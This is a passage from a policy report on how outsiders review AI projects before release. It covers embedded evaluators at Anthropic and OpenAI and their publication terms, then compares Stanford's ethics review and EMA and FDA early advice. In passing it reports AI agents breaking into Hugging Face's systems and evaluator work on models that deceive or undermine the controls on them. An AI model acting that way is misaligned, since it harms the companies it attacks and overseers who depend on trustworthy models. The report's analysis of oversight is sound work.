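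Scorah and Petras themselves raise the objection that a cybersecurity problem called for a cybersecurity response. The objection is convincing on the question of who should use the model, because a union cannot patch an operating system and every organisation that has the model is another place from which someone could steal it. If each organisation had, for illustration, a 0.1 percent chance of having the model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5 percent with 50 organisations and about 18 percent with 200. Anthropic had a good reason to accept more risk to protect water systems and hospitals, but giving the model to a union would have added risk without fixing anything.

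A group does not need access to the model to comment on how long Anthropic should withhold it or whose software should be protected first. Anthropic's measure, the number of people an attack could affect, is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for harm. A shelter for abused women with 5,000 secret addresses would rank low by this measure, even though an attacker who published them could get people killed. Anthropic could answer that the shelter probably runs on the same operating systems as everyone else, so fixing those protects it too. That is a good answer, but those fixes would not protect the specialised program in which the shelter keeps its records.

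Organisations already in the programme had some influence on these choices. Anthropic writes that conversations within the software industry and with governments informed how it expanded the programme.

Scorah and Petras partly blame their own field, which they describe as fragmented and underfunded. A company in a hurry can easily find out who maintains Linux, but it would have a harder time deciding which of several hundred accountability groups to call, and the groups it passed over might not accept the choice. Scorah and Petras want funders to pay for joint projects instead of making small organisations compete.

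Even a group that Anthropic had admitted in April would have arrived late, because Anthropic had already trained the model. The group could have commented on the release, an important decision that was still open, but not on whether to build a model with these abilities.

### Evaluators move into training

External evaluators have gained earlier access than Glasswing's partners had. Until recently, they usually tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their task as confirming or adding evidence to claims about a model's critical abilities and safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often had limited access to the model and little information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

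Testing just before release has a more basic weakness, since a company's staff may use a model for months before customers do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, argued in January 2025 that such testing was inadequate for managing the risks. In the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which made METR's argument much easier to support.

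In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later, OpenAI said that outside groups could assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that this announcement named no partner and set no terms. OpenAI said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work.

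By then, Anthropic had named its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that "embedded" evaluators, unlike earlier ones, can watch a model being developed, follow the decisions about how the company builds and uses it, and talk to employees. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

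Accenture is an odd choice for an independent check. Constantin reports that it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Constantin describes this as Anthropic paying its own evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and would prefer pooled or government funding.

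Later that month, the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of promises that President Trump has called "morally binding". In it, they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators but did not specify how. The promise does not cover organisations that represent workers, patients or other groups.

### The dispute over who controls publication

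A company that gives evaluators access also has to settle what they can publish. Amodei had said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would carry information to a rival.

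Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that with new firms it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

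These replies do not settle whether the anonymous sources were right about 5 October, but Anthropic confirmed that it wanted control over at least some reports. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter from evaluators that called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

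Removing secrets can also remove evidence. Anthropic, for example, treats the amount of computing power it uses as commercially sensitive, but that figure can help an evaluator judge how capable a new model may be. If the company removes it, readers may have to take the evaluator's conclusion on trust.

Evaluators may also soften a report without being ordered to. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two days but needed six, spread over three visits, and got a more complete set of records only on the last. They said OpenAI's feedback had led them to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed.

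They also said they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Most evaluators probably feel the same pressure. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Anthropic's three tiers

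On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted this because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the information would help criminals, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can look at that information on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions. This is also the basic argument for letting outsiders comment on a secret project.

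Reuters reported that six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

News reports differ on how Anthropic restricts customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. Reuters' fuller story describes these as off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe them as information that Anthropic may remove from a report. Both could be true, but the difference matters because an evaluator who has read a document can take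 it into account even without quoting it, while one who has never seen it may not know what is missing.

METR is on the highest of three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is on this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards.

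SecureBio now has a reason to be gentle, because Anthropic will decide on its promotion after reading the review, although it is reasonable to start carefully with an unfamiliar organisation. The need for permission could also distort the public record. If evaluators wrote six favourable reviews and four critical ones, and a company approved all the favourable ones but only half the critical ones, 75 percent of the published reviews would be favourable instead of 60 percent. Nobody has reported that Anthropic has refused permission, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report.

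According to UA.News, Anthropic compared METR's position to that of inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The daily routine is similar, but a bank cannot remove its inspectors, while Anthropic decides how much access METR gets.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models.

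Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete set of terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that normally only OpenAI's employees use, and can read the reasoning the models write out before answering. They can also see selected tests, many records of earlier test runs and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

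Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. If a restriction has meaningfully affected the conclusions, Transluce can say so publicly. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes, will receive the unredacted findings. This prevents OpenAI's managers from withholding awkward passages from the people who oversee them, although the committee cannot inform the public in Transluce's place.

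Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that is harder to defend. Axon's ethics board had a similar rule, which barred members from speaking publicly about any product that never reached production. If OpenAI abandons a worrying model, the public may never hear about it from Transluce, even if OpenAI's staff used the model for months.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) reports that OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

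*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes a rule about what OpenAI employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions over lunch that the company dropped a safety test because models kept failing it, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company a say in whether its employees' criticism reaches the public.

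METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its post that this is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

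| Evaluator | Access | Publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's risk assessment staff | No approval needed | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited to a narrow review | Anthropic must approve | Covered by the approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, records and employees | Own conclusions, with limits on what employees say | Confidential information, including evidence |
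| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but several critics think OpenAI has not provided it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

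Three of the critics are safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for some kind of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. They saw some of the arrangements from the inside, though losing their jobs may have made them judge OpenAI more harshly. The dismissals, justified or not, could make the remaining employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

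OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

None of this contradicts the critics' main point, and Transluce confirms it for one of the four by writing that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's reply is more convincing as a defence of starting with a pilot. Both sides will learn something from six weeks with a few models, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. If that assessment turns out to be equally narrow, it will be hard to describe the pilot as a step towards what Altman promised.

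Thezvi argues that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap may matter more than the missing Slack account.

### Which questions evaluators answer

The arrangements are strong evidence that confidential access before release is feasible. METR has people inside Anthropic and is also due to work inside OpenAI, one of Anthropic's closest competitors. The companies had discussed barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. If they adopted such a rule, it must apply only to individuals, because otherwise METR could not work for both. The companies also do not seem to demand perfect security from their partners. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

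Most of the new arrangements have barely begun, so it is too early to say whether they will prevent leaks. Outside pressure also did a good deal to bring them about. OpenAI said its programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* points to the political pressure that followed the Hugging Face break-in. The companies face far less pressure to show their plans to a union.

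The evaluators examine whether a model is dangerous and whether the company's claims about its safety are true. METR's recent reviews cover subjects such as sabotage, misaligned behaviour and the use of AI to speed up AI research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged, among other things, whether Anthropic had provided adequate information for its main claims. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of that report to reflect the changes the updated review anticipated. An outsider therefore seems to have influenced how Anthropic describes a risk, which is more than most of the advisers in earlier cases could show. Whether Anthropic should be automating its research at all is a separate question.

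If evaluators found that nobody could make a certain model safe, that would be a reason not to build it. Their findings can also help other people object. One recent report described how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models, and some people in the field are now calling for regulation against AI that builds more powerful AI. They needed facts from inside the company, which an outsider working there can supply.

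Technical evaluators can represent the public fairly well on some subjects. Hardly anyone wants a model that sabotages its owner's work, so it does not matter much whether METR or a trade union checks for sabotage. But people disagree about whether a chatbot should act as a teenager's friend or take over the work of a call centre, and skill at testing models does not settle those disagreements.

### Whether any civil society group has comparable access

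No union, patient association or rights group is among the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named. One could fairly say that METR, SecureBio and Transluce speak for a cause, since they are nonprofits with public aims and METR's president has testified to the US Senate. But this report counts them as external evaluators because the companies brought them in to test models and check safety claims. OpenAI did brief its Expert Council on adult mode, but the members sit as individuals, and a briefing gives them far less access than METR has.

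Anthropic has not named the organisations that joined Glasswing in June, and it is in early talks with several possible evaluators besides Hugging Face. Either set could include a civil society group, but that group would probably be there to secure its software or test a model, because those are the purposes of the two programmes.

Money partly explains who gets early access. In August 2026, METR reported around $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, which pays for staff who can spend weeks working in another organization's office. Few charities could match that, but a children's charity would need only a one-page description to object to a chatbot that acts as a child's best friend.

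A charity that wants to comment on a planned product first has to hear about the plan. METR's team at Anthropic may well come across such plans, since embedded evaluators are supposed to follow decisions about how the company uses its models. But commenting on what the products are for is not the team's job, and the team cannot tell a charity about the plans in confidence.

The evaluators' publication rights would also serve such a charity badly. An evaluator can redact much of its evidence and still publish a useful conclusion, such as that a company's safety tests are too weak. But a charity can't explain its objection to an unannounced product without revealing the product. On terms like Transluce's, OpenAI could ask the charity to remove any mention of the product, which would leave the charity unable to say what it had objected to.

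## Early review in other fields: Stanford research proposals and European medicines

Stanford University and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, both get people to show plans to outsiders before carrying them out. Each controls something the applicant wants, so neither has to rely on goodwill. Stanford's reviewers read research proposals before the researchers receive their grants. EMA comments on plans for clinical trials, often years before a company asks for permission to sell the medicine. A gatekeeper is an organisation whose money or permission a project needs. OpenAI, by contrast, did not need anyone's permission to plan an erotic mode for ChatGPT.

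### What Stanford asks researchers to write

American universities already have ethics boards that approve research on people, but the boards' job is to protect the participants. Under US rules, they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A team developing a sensor to detect stress in office workers therefore has to protect the volunteers who try it, but the board will not ask what employers might do with it later.

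Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to ask that kind of question. Most AI researchers at Stanford do not need the ethics board's approval, but they often need funding. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who co-chairs the review, told the university's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that applications for internal funding were the "one point of leverage" available. HAI agreed to hold back each team's grant until the team had completed the review.

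*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the two-part statement that applicants must write. Applicants first set out the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then name principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. For example, if a health care algorithm might work worse for Black patients, the principle could be to test all such algorithms on under-represented groups, and the team would explain how it will collect the data. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

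The requirement still applies. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, the institute expected to award about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. Applicants had two pages for their research idea and one for the statement, and the selection criteria included the reviewers' recommendations.

### How the panel responds

HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals first and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each one, usually a specialist in the field and someone from a different discipline. The panel has included anthropologists, computer scientists, doctors and philosophers. Each reader writes comments for the researchers and rates their own level of concern from 1 to 5, but the researchers never see the rating. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that raised the most concern, then either recommends a project or asks the team to respond.

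Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* puts this exchange at one to two weeks. The researchers reply in writing, and any promises they make become part of their statement. The first comments are anonymous, and one of the chairs handles the discussion after that, so that panel members do not have to argue with their colleagues.

One of the larger projects was an AI tutor for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use it to replace teachers, and the researchers promised to design it for classrooms with a teacher present. The panel also pointed out that if the tutor was rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term, it might concentrate on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. This comment was about the problem formulation, and the panel made it before the team had received any money to build the tutor. The researchers replied that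 this was one of the questions they meant to study, and promised to work with experts on educational equity.

When the two sides disagree, the chairs continue the discussion and recommend against funding only as a last resort. HAI kept the final decision. In the first year the panel eventually supported every proposal, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

The workplace stress sensor was one of the projects the panel approved. The researchers acknowledged that oppressive employers might use it to watch their staff, but at first they promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific features, the team explained how it would protect the data, but not what should happen once a company sold the device. The team eventually promised to describe the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this.

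The review happened early, but civil society did not take part. The panel consisted of Stanford faculty, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community stakeholders an "obvious limitation". A union might have asked for much more than a paragraph in a journal article, which a company that copies the sensor can ignore, or it might have argued that nobody should build a device that lets a manager measure an employee's stress.

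### What researchers said it changed

In about a year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones (29 percent).

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the people leading the small projects, and 23 of the 35 answered. Fifty-eight percent of them said the review had influenced the design of their research, though with so few answers the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 37 to 77 percent. The figure was not much higher, at 67 percent, among those whom the panel had asked to respond. Writing the statement may itself have influenced some of the designs. One engineer described setting aside two hours to think of bad uses for the technology, so that the team would not be embarrassed in front of the panel.

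The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, from 15 projects, only four could name a concrete change they had made. Two of the changes were large. One team, which had been studying well-being in buildings, considered turning the whole project into research on privacy, with buildings as one application. Six other researchers were at such an early stage that they could only say they expected the review to affect their work. Another thought the comments might have changed the project, but they concerned data the team had already collected, even though the review came before funding.

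All of these answers are self-reported. Nobody recorded what the researchers had planned before they wrote their statements, and there was no comparison group. Researchers who had just received a grant may also have judged the process generously, although the interviewers came from outside the review and the funding programme. Some had applied for these grants partly because of the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most researchers.

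The panel's written comments are better evidence that outside readers add something. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised at least one issue that the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers may have thought of some of these issues and left them out of a short statement, as one interviewee complained, but that probably doesn't explain all 26 cases.

Every respondent was willing to go through the review again, but 37 percent of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if they had to. A voluntary service would have missed these people and could not have found out whether their projects were contestable. The main advantage of a gatekeeper is that researchers do not choose which of their HAI projects the panel sees, which largely removes the selection problem within that programme.

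### Later results and other funders

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). HAI reported this in a reply to NSF, a US government research funder, which had asked how to include ethical and social risks in its own grant reviews. Bias was a concern in 80 percent of the HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent, worsening inequality in 60 percent and the exclusion of affected communities in 26 percent. These figures don't measure how many projects changed.

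One team wanted to build a tool to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while writing its statement that someone could use it to design poisons. The team proposed to publicise the tool's appropriate uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures. After consulting federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the researchers decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help.

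If no feasible safeguard is good enough, the reviewers explain to the team why the benefits do not justify the risks, and then inform the funder. Stanford HAI does not say how often this has happened. That number would be more useful than another satisfaction survey because it would show whether the panel can turn down a proposal.

Other funders also tie funding to ethics review, on a larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union's research programme put every proposal it considered funding through an ethics procedure. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, add that when a project raises complex issues, the European Research Council writes the researchers' promises into the grant contract. A contract like that would have made the tutor team's promise about teachers much firmer.

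Waeiss and colleagues, who have helped run Stanford's review, worry about scale, because reading thousands of proposals takes a lot of expert time and a hurried panel can end up just working through a checklist. After the first year, the organisers thought that having staff sort the proposals first could roughly halve the number faculty had to read.

Scientific journals and conferences can also act as gatekeepers, but usually only after the research is done. In 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS accepted several papers only on ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). Rejection at that stage may discourage the next team, but it cannot change what the first team decided to build.

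A funder, by contrast, can withhold only its own money. Bernstein and colleagues answer the concern that their review threatens academic freedom by noting that researchers can seek funding elsewhere. That is a fair answer, but it also means a determined team could avoid the review.

### How a medicine company asks for advice

EMA has offered scientific advice since 1996, and its *Scientific advice and protocol assistance* describes the steps. A company sends EMA its plan with a list of questions and its own proposed answers. It might ask whether the people in a planned trial are representative of those who will take the medicine, or whether the trial lasts long enough. Two members of a working party each form a team of assessors from national agencies. If the working party disagrees with the plan, it can call the company to a meeting and suggest alternatives. EMA's main committee for human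 medicines then adopts the final advice.

The procedure takes about 40 days in writing, or 70 if it includes a meeting. Companies do not have to ask for advice, and the answer does not bind them or EMA. But EMA (2025) tells developers to ask for it before critical stages, not in the middle of a trial.

Companies have a strong reason to ask for EMA's advice. *Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies* cites an analysis by Hofer and colleagues of applications from 2008 to 2012, in which 85 percent of the applications that had received and followed the advice were approved, compared with 41 percent of those that had not. Part of the gap probably exists because experienced companies with good medicines are also better at following advice. But even a small effect can make the advice valuable. If a hypothetical medicine would earn €500 million once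 approved, and advice raised its chance of approval by two percentage points, the advice would be worth €10 million.

### One patient and a confidentiality agreement

Patients joined these discussions in 2005, after people with rare diseases asked to take part, and EMA extended the practice to other medicines in 2013. *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA* (Murphy, Bere and colleagues, 2022) explains that EMA staff meet every month to decide which requests would benefit from a patient's view. Patients take part in about one in five procedures that include clinical questions.

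EMA looks for suitable people through its database of more than 180 organisations and 500 individuals. It usually invites one patient or carer, sometimes two. They must be able to read English but need no training in medicine development.

EMA's *Participating in Scientific Advice procedures* (2025), a set of training slides for patients, explains that the agency sends them documents only after they have declared any competing interests and signed a confidentiality agreement. Patients get the same papers as the scientific experts, without a plain-language summary, but staff point out the relevant sections and offer to explain them by phone. Patients can then comment in writing or at the meeting.

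EMA concedes in the slides that its rules on competing interests "can be restrictive in some cases". Someone who has advised several drug companies about a disease may know a lot about trials but may be unable to take part because of that work. For a rare disease, there may be few other people to ask.

The patient takes part as an individual, even when a patient association suggested them. This places them somewhere between civil society and the ordinary users of a product. A representative of an association would normally want to ask its members what they think, but a patient bound by confidentiality cannot show them the plan, so EMA gets one informed opinion rather than the view of an organisation.

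That opinion can still change the problem formulation. Every trial needs an endpoint, the result by which the company will judge whether the medicine works. Choosing one is much like choosing what an AI model should predict. Suppose a company plans to test a medicine for a muscle-wasting disease by measuring how far people can walk in six minutes. A patient who already uses a wheelchair could point out that the trial leaves her out, and that she would be happy just to lift a cup again. The company could change the endpoint by rewriting a few pages.

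EMA answers the questions the company asks, based on the company's documents, so a patient cannot easily object that the company should be developing a different medicine. Google's roundtable worked under a similar limit when a team asked it to check a list of harms.

### How often patients changed the advice

Murphy and colleagues studied the years 2017 to 2020, when 478 patients took part. The EMA employee who coordinated each procedure received a survey afterwards, and the researchers analysed 371 completed surveys. They do not separately report the number of procedures.

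The coordinators reported that patients' comments led to further reflection in 52 percent of cases and changed the final advice letter in 20 percent. In 15 percent, the patient raised an issue that had not come up before. In 90 percent of the cases where the letter stayed the same, the patient had agreed with the company's plan.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what happened when patients disagreed. The letter changed in about 74 of the 371 cases, or 20 percent. In about 30 of the other 297, the patient had not agreed with the plan. If every change came from a disagreement, patients got at least something they wanted in 74 of 104 disputes, or about 70 percent. The real rate is probably lower, because a patient may have liked a plan and suggested an addition. It would still be a better record than most advisers to AI companies have, among those whose results are public.

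But a change to the letter did not necessarily change the trial. The advice is not binding, and Murphy and colleagues did not check what the companies did with it. The survey also did not distinguish between an extra sentence and a new endpoint. EMA had chosen procedures in which it expected patients to be useful, so the figure would probably be lower if patients took part in all of them. EMA's own staff judged the patients' influence, and the researchers who ran the study also worked there. One of them later joined the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

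A separate survey of the patients drew 125 responses. About three quarters of respondents felt that EMA had taken their comments into account. The main complaints were that the documents were complicated and the deadlines short.

EMA does not publish its detailed advice while a company is developing a medicine. Once the medicine is approved, EMA publishes a summary of the company's questions, the main points of the advice and whether the company followed it. A company that ignores the advice therefore knows that people may later read that it did. *Ethical oversight in impact evaluations* proposes a similar arrangement for researchers who test social programmes. An outside committee would advise them, and they would keep the final decision but explain in print any departure from its guidance.

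EMA's summaries cover only medicines that reach the market. If a company drops a medicine after a patient calls the trial pointless, no summary will appear, and readers would underestimate how much patients had achieved.

### Confidential meetings at the FDA

The FDA offers medical device makers a similar route called a Pre-Submission. The company sends specific questions about a device it plans to submit and gets written feedback and, if it wants one, a meeting. Under the FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025), the agency keeps even the existence of such a request confidential, within the limits of disclosure law.

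The scheme is voluntary. The FDA has found its feedback most effective when companies ask for it before they run their tests. A company does not have to resolve every concern the FDA raises, but its later application should explain why it took a different approach. The FDA also recommends these meetings to companies that want advance permission for a range of future changes to a device. Such permission could suit AI software, which developers often update after release.

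FDA staff give the feedback on a Pre-Submission, so the process shows that companies will trust a regulator with secret plans, but they might not trust a charity with them. A nonprofit can ask the FDA for a meeting about general policy, but that does not let it see any company's unannounced device.

At EMA, a patient does see the company's plan. Murphy and colleagues did not study leaks, but companies' requests for advice increased as EMA involved more patients, so the patients evidently did not deter many companies.

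### What AI companies would gain by coming early

| | Stanford's review | EMA's scientific advice | FDA Pre-Submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant wants | A grant | Later approval | Later approval |
| Compulsory | Yes | No | No |
| Who comments | University faculty | Regulators, sometimes with a patient | FDA staff |
| Power to stop the project | Can advise the funder not to pay | None at this stage | None at this stage |

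Companies use the two voluntary schemes because a regulator will later decide whether to approve their products. AI software that counts as a medical device also needs approval, so its makers already have a reason to seek early advice. A company planning a companion chatbot or a tool for ranking job applicants usually does not need a regulator's approval before launch, so it can skip early review without putting an approval at risk.

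Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could require review by tying it to something teams need, such as permission to hire. A team would get no new engineers until it had answered the reviewers. This would reach managers who would never volunteer for review, and the review would happen at about the right time. But the company's own leaders would enforce the requirement, and they usually set a project's objective. Leaders who are attached to an idea, as Axon's chief executive was to the Taser drone, can waive the requirement.

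Companies would find it harder to avoid early review if an outside customer or investor required it. Amsterdam used its public tender to make AI suppliers help gather residents' views, and a hospital or school district could refuse to buy software whose purpose no outside group had examined. This would work for products with large institutional buyers but would do little about apps that people download themselves.

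Some companies may seek early review to protect their reputation. In the Stanford survey, 73 percent of respondents thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely, and Bernstein and colleagues had begun to hear from companies that wanted something similar. Reputation is a weaker incentive than a regulator's approval, and it works best on companies that already expect criticism.

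### Who runs the process, and how fast

A company that asks EMA for advice does not choose the patient, check the patient for conflicts of interest or write the final letter. It cannot look for a more agreeable patient if it dislikes the comments.

AI companies mostly run their own consultations, as Google, Axon and OpenAI did, and even ECNL depended on Discord for access. Regulators can be independent organisers in AI sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision. Stanford is an intermediate case because the panel is separate from the institute that awards the grants, but the panel members and the researchers all work for the university.

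An independent organiser is probably the easiest part of the European model to copy, because it requires only an agreement and some money. But unless the organiser controls something the company wants, it has to wait for the company to invite it.

Review time is a bigger obstacle when products are developed quickly. A 70-day procedure takes up about 4 percent of a five-year development programme, but it would take up more than three quarters of the schedule for a team that plans to build and launch an AI feature in three months. Stanford's one to two weeks would be much easier to fit in, though its reviews are that fast partly because the reviewers already know how to read a research proposal.

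### When reviewers do not want the product

Companies can be fairly comfortable inviting comments from patients, because patients usually want the treatment to succeed too, even if they dislike the endpoint or the number of hospital visits. In roughly seven out of ten of the cases that Murphy and colleagues studied, the patient agreed with the plan and the advice did not change.

Some AI products have reviewers of this kind. An association of blind people would probably welcome an app that describes what is in front of a phone's camera, and could give useful advice about which mistakes are dangerous. Patient associations may also welcome software that detects a disease earlier. EMA's arrangement could work for these products with little change.

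It transfers badly to products that one side wants and the other does not. A job applicant doesn't particularly want an employer to score her more efficiently. A union that sees a plan to automate a call centre may want the project to fail, and better measures of success will not change its mind. A company would hear many more objections to having the product at all than drug companies hear from patients, so it would have less reason to ask.

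Reviewers are also more likely to keep a plan confidential when they share the company's aims. A patient who leaked a trial plan might delay a medicine she needs, while a union official who leaked the call-centre plan might save the members' jobs. Even if both signed the same confidentiality agreement and intended to keep it, the official would be under far more pressure to break it.

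## How a confidential early-review channel could work

A confidential early-review channel is a standing arrangement that lets outsiders comment on a company's unannounced projects within agreed limits on what they can disclose. No AI company appears to run one for civil society. The channel described below combines parts of existing schemes with new elements. Nobody has tested the combination, and its deadlines and sums of money are suggestions.

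The closest thing to a published manual is *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, published in 2025 by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit and one of the partners in Google's roundtable. It is largely a set of questions for companies, including whether people can take part without a formal non-disclosure agreement, who chooses them, whether they can veto a product, and what protects them from retaliation if they expose a problem. These are good questions, but a channel for contestable projects needs firmer rules, because the guidance lets the company decide the answers, end the exercise at any time, and keep control of what it has learned.

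### What starts a review

If managers choose which projects to submit, they will tend to leave out the ones most likely to meet objections. Review should therefore start automatically when a team asks for something it needs, such as its first staff or a budget above $100,000. Bernstein and colleagues, who studied Stanford's ethics review, suggested tying company reviews to permission to hire. At that point the team usually has little more than an idea, so it would lose little by changing its plans.

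Charities could not read about every project. Suppose a company gets 60 such requests a year, and 12 of them concern children, jobs, credit, health, policing or companionship. Reviewers would read all 12, plus six chosen at random from the other 48 to check whether the list of subjects is too short. If they objected to the premise of two of those six, they would probably object to about 16 of the 48, and the list would need to be longer. Six is a small sample, so the company would have to combine several years of results before relying on that estimate.

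One review may not be enough. At CarCorp, the seller of car-finance leads, analysts proposed the credit-score cut-off well after the project had begun. Teams would send reviewers a short update whenever they changed what the system predicts or who it is for, and reviewers could ask to reopen the discussion.

### A two-page memo

The team writes a memo with four parts: the problem, the people affected, the alternatives and the conditions for stopping. In the problem section, the team states what the system will predict or produce as a stand-in for the real goal. The people affected include those who will never use the product, and the alternatives include at least one without AI.

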